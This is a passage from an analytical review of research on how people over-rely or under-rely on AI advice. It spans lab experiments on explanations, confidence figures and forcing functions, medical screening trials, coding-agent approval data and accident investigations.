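Following the AI more often raises the share of disagreements a person gets right if p, the share in which the AI is right, is above one half, and lowers it if p is below one half. Suppose someone follows the AI in 80% of disagreements. If the AI is right in 90% of them, she gets 74% right and would get 90% by always following it, so she under-relies. If the AI is right in 30% of them, she gets 38% right and would get 70% by never following it, so she over-relies. An experiment with only wrong advice would measure 80% in both cases and could not distinguish them. It sets p to zero, so every decision to follow the AI counts as over-reliance and under-reliance is impossible. An experiment with only right advice has the opposite defect.

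Shaw and Nave's first experiment included both correct and faulty advice, so it can show how much the mix affects the result. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, access would improve their overall accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. The gain would be about 5 points if it was right 50% of the time and about 21 points if it was right 90% of the time. If the experiment had included only faulty advice, it would have found a loss of about 14 points.

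Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* under-relied on the AI on balance, even though they accepted about 60% of its wrong advice, which on its own would suggest serious over-reliance. The AI was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored 75% for appropriate reliance by accepting all its advice. Their actual scores were between 61.8% and 66.9%. When they overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

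Studying wrong advice by itself is still useful because it shows how much damage an AI does when it fails. A hospital might want to know that an error in its software would both change a doctor's diagnosis and make her more confident in it, even if such errors are rare. To work out whether the doctor should follow the software less often, the hospital also needs to know how often the software is right when it disagrees with her.

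### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, studied under-reliance on forecasting algorithms. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

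In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people advice on numerical estimates and said that it came from either an algorithm or a person. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than other people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. People may begin with a high opinion of an algorithm and lower it sharply after errors. The tasks also differed, and later syntheses suggest that the task matters. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) statistically combines the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people prefer AI when they think it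 is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends on context, is changing quickly and often arises from how researchers study it.

Many of these studies measure preferences, which can differ from reliance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which radiologists rated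 identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI but relied on it just as much.

Recent experiments find little aversion to advice from language models on questions with a right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants adopted a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured the weight people gave to advice, meaning how far they moved their forecasts towards it. The weight was 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, though the wide margins of error for the two AIs overlap. All three weights are well above the one third that Marcoccia and colleagues give as typical of earlier research on advice.

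People can under-rely on an AI without disliking it. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment similarly gave their own evidence too much weight. Shaw and Nave's participants got 29% of the questions wrong even when the chatbot was accurate, mostly because they had not consulted it.

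### Hundreds of experiments combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

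The average hides a large difference between two kinds of experiment. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so on most of these tasks the team could have matched a stronger AI by always accepting its answer. The shortfall means that people's changes to the AI's answers did more harm than good on average, though it doesn't show whether people overruled the AI too often or merely in the wrong cases.

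Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one earlier study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But people also had more knowledge of their own to contribute when classifying birds, so they could have achieved this result without being any better at judging the AI.

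*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis that covers only generative AI. It uses AI agents to find papers, extract their results and update the analysis as new research appears. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review.

| Synthesis | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
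| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| 2026, generative AI only | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap, so the figures are not good evidence that teams have become better or worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer synthesis include the AI working alone, and those experiments may be unusual. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work and had a second AI system from a different family check more. The agreement between the two reviews is reassuring, but both average over very different tasks, so neither can predict how a particular team will perform.

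### Difficulty and feedback

Jones and colleagues showed that people are easier to persuade when they are unsure. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible. On the first four, the AI was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

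| Fifth question | Students learn the right answers | AI right on first four | AI wrong on first four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no statistically clear difference to the students' reliance on it, even though they had discussed four questions with it. Their reliance started high and fell only when they learned that the AI had been wrong, rather than building up slowly as the AI proved reliable. This pattern would reconcile algorithm aversion with algorithm appreciation.

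The 67% of students who gave up a confident right answer after feedback made the better choice on the evidence they had, though it looks like over-reliance. They had just seen the AI be right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Feedback increased the number of harmful switches here because it gave students a good reason to trust the AI, which then gave them a wrong answer.

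In the experiment with confident right answers, 42% of students switched after a persuasive conversation, but only 17% did after a single message stating the AI's answer. Experiments that show only a recommendation may therefore underestimate reliance on chatbots, although ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to defend a false answer.

A lack of feedback may explain some of the disappointing results for human-AI teams. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. On average, teams with feedback exceeded the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.12, and teams without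 it fell 0.17 short. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain their better results. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random in their experiment with confident right answers, so their results are good evidence that feedback changes reliance. But the AI was always wrong on the final question, so we can't tell from that question whether feedback makes people more accurate with an AI that is usually right.

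## Experiments on correcting reliance

Besides giving feedback, designers can try to correct over-reliance and under-reliance by explaining the AI's advice, showing how reliable it is, or making people think before they accept it. These methods might change how often people follow the AI or how well they tell right advice from wrong (the reliance loss and discrimination loss of Guo and colleagues). An experiment can separate these two effects only if it reports how people respond to right advice as well as to wrong advice.

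### Explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people notice when those reasons are bad. Participants solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight pictures completes a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Twenty students worked alone and got 24.6% right. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap of the image or the AI's own probabilities. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from each other.

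The four kinds of support seemed to differ more in error recovery, which is how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues first published the study in April as "The Persuasion Paradox" and concluded that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without consistently making them more accurate. In their August revision, which has a new title, they are more cautious and report that error recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055) and that the best kind depends on the task.

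The caution is justified, but a p-value just above the usual .05 threshold doesn't show that the explanations were harmless. With 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The task mattered in a second experiment, in which 80 students answered questions from the law school admission test. The AI was again right on six out of ten questions. The table compares the two kinds of support (a few of its figures are calculated from the others).

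| Task and support | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law school test, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law school test, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The first two columns add up to at most 100% for someone who accepts the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. People with explanations reached about 100% on the puzzles and 137% on the law school test, so explanations seem to have helped them tell right advice from wrong on the test but not on the puzzles. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60% on the test. People given explanations by human experts scored 55.5%, and those given only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. One reason to doubt these results is that the paper gives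 the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery on these questions, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

Other recent experiments are less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model led people to follow the AI more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. The AI was fairly accurate, so accepting more of its advice at random should have helped, which means people probably became worse at choosing which advice to accept. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, and fewer people outperformed the AI with them than with a neutral explanation or none. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that recommendations with explanations can lead to worse decisions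 than recommendations alone.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason for such failures. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of catching a mistake, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier.

They give the model in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let q be how likely the person thinks the AI is to be wrong, and G the gain from replacing a wrong answer with the right one. If a check always leads to the right answer, it is worth up to q × G. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to do the task oneself. An explanation therefore changes what people do only if

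effort of checking the explanation < q × G < effort of doing the task alone

Suppose a right answer pays 20 cents and the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, so checking its answer is worth 4 cents. If solving a large maze takes effort worth 10 cents and following a highlighted route takes effort worth 2 cents, people will check the AI's answer only when they have the route. If solving a small maze takes effort worth 1 cent, they will check with or without the route. If the explanation for the large maze is instead a long list of directions that takes effort worth 8 cents to follow, they will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

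The experiments used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the right one 80% of the time. In the first, 340 people solved either small and medium mazes or large ones. Highlighting the route as an explanation did not clearly change over-reliance on the small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy on the large ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than the highlighted route, and about as much as no explanation. In a version where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw it. In a separate experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent.

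These results fit the model well, but the mazes were a favourable test. Every wrong answer came with a route that visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the route would find the mistake. A language model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer without any such visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted that explanations would help on medium mazes. When they didn't, the researchers suggested that those mazes were not hard enough. The model can fit almost any result this way unless researchers measure the effort separately. A last experiment with 76 people partly did this by estimating how much money explanations were worth to them. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

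The model could also explain the contrast that Cohen and colleagues found. A reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that the two experiments also used different models and explanations.

*Raising the Stakes* (2024) later found that performance pressure improved decisions made with AI advice, which fits the idea that people check more when they benefit more from a right answer. Explanations had a similar effect, but the two effects were not additive. Explanations could also increase over-reliance. The model doesn't predict this, because an explanation that people don't check should leave their reliance unchanged.

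### Displayed confidence and past performance

When an answer is too hard to check, it helps to know how often the AI is right in similar cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some explanations showed two similar examples with the AI's predictions for them. When people correctly overrode the AI, it had often been wrong on both examples.

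In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a numerical version of this idea with 272 people, who each judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40, and participants learned the correct answer after each decision. One group had no AI and scored 78.0%. The others saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with one of three figures: its overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. To decide which individuals were similar, the researchers trained a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions) to predict where the AI would be wrong, and used the tree's groups.

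The table shows the odds of following the AI relative to the group that saw only predictions. "Flagged" errors came with a figure below 80%, and "confident" errors with a figure above 80%.

| Figure shown | Score | Right advice | Flagged errors | Confident errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
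| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Showing the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by similar amounts, though the increases for wrong advice were not statistically significant. People relied on the AI more but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The two figures that varied from case to case did help them tell the difference. People followed more of the right advice and fewer of the errors that the figures flagged, but they also followed more of the errors the AI made confidently. The researchers had picked the cases so that half of the AI's errors were confident. A figure that flagged more of the errors would presumably have helped more.

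Both groups with case-by-case figures scored significantly higher than the group without AI, but the researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Compared with the group that saw only predictions, which is a fairer baseline, the group shown confidence scored 3.5 points higher and the group shown accuracy on similar cases scored 2.5 points higher. The standard error is about 1.7 for each difference, so only the gain from confidence is larger than chance would easily produce.

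*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a paper for doctors based on the same experiment, recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases and calls this especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data give little support for that claim. People shown this accuracy figure followed confident errors more often than people shown no figure. They followed them less often than people shown the AI's confidence, but this difference was not significant.

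Another option is to warn people about an AI's limits before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated 15 AI predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. Some participants got a basic introduction, and others saw examples of confident or uncertain predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction. This warning affected ratings of individual predictions compared with the basic introduction, but not consistently. Which introduction people got explained about 3% of the variation in how closely their ratings matched the AI's performance, while the set of cases they saw explained more than 30%.

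Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand. But part of that 30% arises simply because the AI was more accurate on some sets of cases than on others. People who rated every prediction 70 out of 100 would have been closer to the truth on some sets even if they had noticed nothing. The set of cases explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

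The ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants were never told which predictions were right. With feedback, most of Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct for a misleading confidence figure within 50 trials. The skin-lesion study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the warning would change anyone's reliance.

### Forcing people to think first

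Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals and decided which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, click a button to reveal it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

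| Questions | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The figures imply that accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which would explain why overall accuracy barely changed. People rejected more good advice and more bad advice, but the increase was larger for bad advice, so they probably also got slightly better at telling the two apart.

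If people behaved the same way at other error rates, forcing would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 20% of the time. This threshold is rough, because small errors in the overall scores would move it a lot. On the same assumption, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 percentage points with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

Forcing also takes time and annoys people. A 30-second wait per scan would add 20 minutes to a radiologist's list of forty patients. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to perform better when the AI was wrong with designs they liked and trusted less. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others on the full question, which included choosing the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose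 from 3% to 6%, a change that was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What* notes that forcing increased automation bias in some studies. Using forcing methods only at certain moments may work better. In *Adjust for Trust*, pauses that depended on the user's current trust reduced over-reliance.

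### Which remedies hold across tasks

None of these remedies has worked on every task. Showing the AI's confidence helped people judge incomes and gave the highest error recovery on Cohen and colleagues' puzzles. But it did no better than showing the answer alone on the law school test, where the AI had often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. A confidence figure can help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only if it differs between them. Designers can measure this difference from the AI's past answers before they show the figure, so confidence is the remedy whose success is easiest to predict.

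The effects of explanations are harder to predict. Explanations helped on large mazes and the law school test, where people could compare the reasons with the maze or question in front of them, but finding out whether people can and will do this on a new task usually takes an experiment. The evidence that forcing works generally is the weakest. Its clearest success came with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, and it failed in the psychiatric study. Overall accuracy figures and persuasive explanations mostly change how much people rely on the AI, so they can help people who under-rely on a good system but will make over-reliance worse.

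Even the successes may not carry over to professional work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that many reliance experiments use simulated AI systems and online workers, who may not represent the people who make complex decisions. The maze and meal experiments used both. The income experiment used a real AI, but its participants were members of the public recruited online, so its results are a weak basis for advice to doctors.

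## Deployed systems and surveys

Participants in laboratory experiments risk a few cents and use an AI for an hour or less. Doctors, programmers and drivers use AI for months or years, and its mistakes can injure people or destroy their work. Data from these settings can show how reliance develops over time and whether people are more careful when they have more to lose.

Unlike experimenters, researchers who use field data usually don't know what the person would have decided without the machine, so they can't calculate a reliance level. They also rarely know the correct answer in every case. A hospital may wait years to find out about a cancer it missed, and a software company learns of a fault only if someone notices it.

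### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find cancers.

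| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also describes interim results in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

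The first row counts a cancer as missed only if someone diagnosed it before the next screening (or within two years). The table implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If equally many cancers had appeared between screenings in both groups, the share detected would still have risen to 78%. So about two thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these might not have caused symptoms for years, but the improvement was in invasive cancers, which makes this less of a worry.

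The trial is strong evidence that the whole arrangement works, but it shows little about how radiologists responded to the software. Much of the reliance was built into the procedure, because when the software sent a mammogram to one reader instead of two, the hospital was relying on it whatever the radiologist thought. The published results don't show how often radiologists changed their minds because of the software, or whether the gain came from better readings or from giving the riskiest mammograms more attention.

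*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women for more tests with AI and 2.0% without, and found 6.1 and 5.1 cancers per 1,000. Two extra recalls per 1,000 women therefore went with about one extra cancer, while normally only about one recall in four leads to a cancer. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, but would probably have been higher with AI if radiologists had accepted every suggestion. These figures are rounded, and the difference in detection was not quite statistically significant at that stage.

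An overall gain can also hide losses. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a study in which radiologists read the same 758 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms. The AI did more harm than good if missing a cancer is worse than about three false alarms, and most people would say it is. The balance would be different in a hospital, because half of these women had cancer and the researchers had calibrated the AI for real screening, where far fewer do. But researchers can count both the extra cancers found and the extra cancers missed only if the same mammograms are read both ways, which wasn't done in the Swedish trial because each woman had one kind of screening.

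### Does skill fade?

People who rely on a machine for long enough may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

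The clinics switched the AI on for some days and off for others, much like the random removal of assistance that could measure reliance in shared control. The detection rate was 25.3% on days with AI, 3 percentage points higher than on days without it, but both rates were below the one from before the AI arrived. Because random removal compares only periods with and without the AI, it misses any change that the AI has already caused.

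The low detection rate on AI days also casts doubt on the idea that lost skill explains everything. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, the clinics should have reached about 34% on AI days. Either the doctors relied on the software so heavily that they did worse with it than they once had alone, or something else changed at the same time. Poland's suspension of its national screening programme in January 2022 may have played a part, because it let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but other differences between the patients, or busier days, may have contributed to it.

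The clinic with the highest initial rate had the largest drop, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the doctors seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous kind. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill and looked less carefully on days without it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

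| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, and that these doctors returned to about their original level afterwards. Experienced doctors showed no clear change. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no clear difference to these doctors while they were using it, and people who hardly rely on a system are unlikely to lose skill because of it. Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found signs of lasting improvement, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

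Loss of skill would complicate every measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time and her software 85%. If she knows only these two track records, she should follow her own judgement. If months of using the software lower her accuracy to 80%, she should follow the software, and an evaluation based on her current ability will rate this reliance as appropriate. Yet her patients now get the right answer 85% of the time instead of 90%. Hospitals can detect this decline only if they measure doctors' unaided performance before they introduce the AI.

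### Experienced users of coding agents

Software companies can observe reliance in much more detail, because their products record each approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

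As users gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its steps individually but interrupt it more often. If trust means checking less often, as in some game-theoretic models, the first change suggests that trust rises and the second that it falls. Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

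That is plausible, but the interruption rate alone doesn't establish that experienced users watch closely. Beginners can stop the agent by refusing permission, so some of the increase may come from experienced users interrupting where beginners would refuse. Many interruptions also aren't meant to catch errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing information or corrections in 32% of cases and reacting to a slow, stuck or excessive agent in 17%. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so the comparison may partly reflect who left.

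A second report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), found that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share of the actions were harmless. It also excludes the 25% of sessions that start with permission checks turned off.

To find out what people miss, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

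Models of learning would predict this decline. In the Beta model with equal weights and starting totals of 1 and 1, 50 harmless requests in a row reduce the expected chance of a harmful one from 50% to 2%. Whether people should then stop reading the requests depends on the possible damage. Reading a command takes a few seconds, but a bad one can delete a database. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to check than someone at work. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve them carelessly. The low detection rate is still hard to dismiss, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

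In the same report, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them more to judge for the effort of reading it. Designers who want people to check an agent might therefore get more from asking one well-placed question than from asking many small ones.

### Twice as much code to review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI shows a smaller increase, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time and may or may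 not be due to AI.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which seems to show that the extra code was as good as the old code, but people were also checking less. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

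Less checking can hide a fall in quality, because

share reversed = share that are faulty × chance that someone notices and reverses the fault

Developers would reverse 2% of changes whether 4% were faulty and they caught half of those, or 6% were faulty and they caught a third. He and colleagues therefore treat the flat reversal rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out faults that nobody has found yet.

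Much of the decline in human review was probably due to workload rather than greater trust in AI, since reviewers had twice as many changes to review. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Reviewers were therefore apparently no more lenient with AI's code than with their colleagues' code. A model that inferred trust from how often people check would still have estimated a large rise in trust at this company.

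Other data show similar changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. The second figure again suggests that reviewers have less time for everything, although some of the "other" changes probably involved AI that left no trace. Changes made with AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, unlike at He and colleagues' company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI in open-source projects received no explicit review. For these changes, contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members, the opposite of the pattern for code written without AI.

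### Crashes, court filings and the missing denominator

Some of the most detailed accounts of over-reliance come from accident investigations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in which a car using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road, as the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* explains.

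In San Antonio, the driver was probably distracted by the car's navigation system, according to findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag. In Philadelphia, the driver had drunk alcohol, was probably using a phone and was driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB attributed the distraction in both cases to over-reliance on the automation. It also faulted the system, which allowed the excessive speed in Philadelphia.

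These are clear cases of over-reliance by the designer's standard, which counts any driver who stops watching as over-relying. It is less clear how much the automation contributed, because people also drink and use phones in ordinary cars, and nobody can observe how the Philadelphia driver would have behaved in one. The investigations are better evidence of how over-reliance can kill than of how often it occurs.

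Adding up such cases doesn't solve this problem. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. That number depends on several things:

known incidents = uses × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × share of uncaught errors that come to light

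Only the third factor is about how people supervise the machine. More cars on the road, a worse system or a more active regulator would also raise the count.

The number of AI errors that reach courts doesn't show how often people catch them before filing, unless we also know how many drafts contained them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects cases in which someone submitted material invented by AI, such as citations of rulings that don't exist. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that he had found at least 490 such filings. Suppose that 1% of drafts written with AI contain an invented citation and courts notice every one they receive. If people had used AI for a million filings, 10,000 drafts would have contained one, and the filers would have caught about 95% of them. If they had used it for 50,000 filings, 500 drafts would have contained one, and the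 filers would have caught almost none.

Even with a perfect denominator, incident counts would leave out under-reliance. Charlotin's collection doesn't include a lawyer who spends a day rechecking accurate research, and incident counts also miss a driver who crashes after switching off a system that would have braked.

The individual court cases are still better evidence of misplaced trust than unreviewed code, because looking up a ruling takes minutes and checking code takes far longer. Submitting an invented ruling can also lead to a fine or a lost case. If people weigh the effort of checking against the harm it prevents, those who don't check must think an error is very unlikely, or not know that AI can invent rulings.

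### What people say about trust

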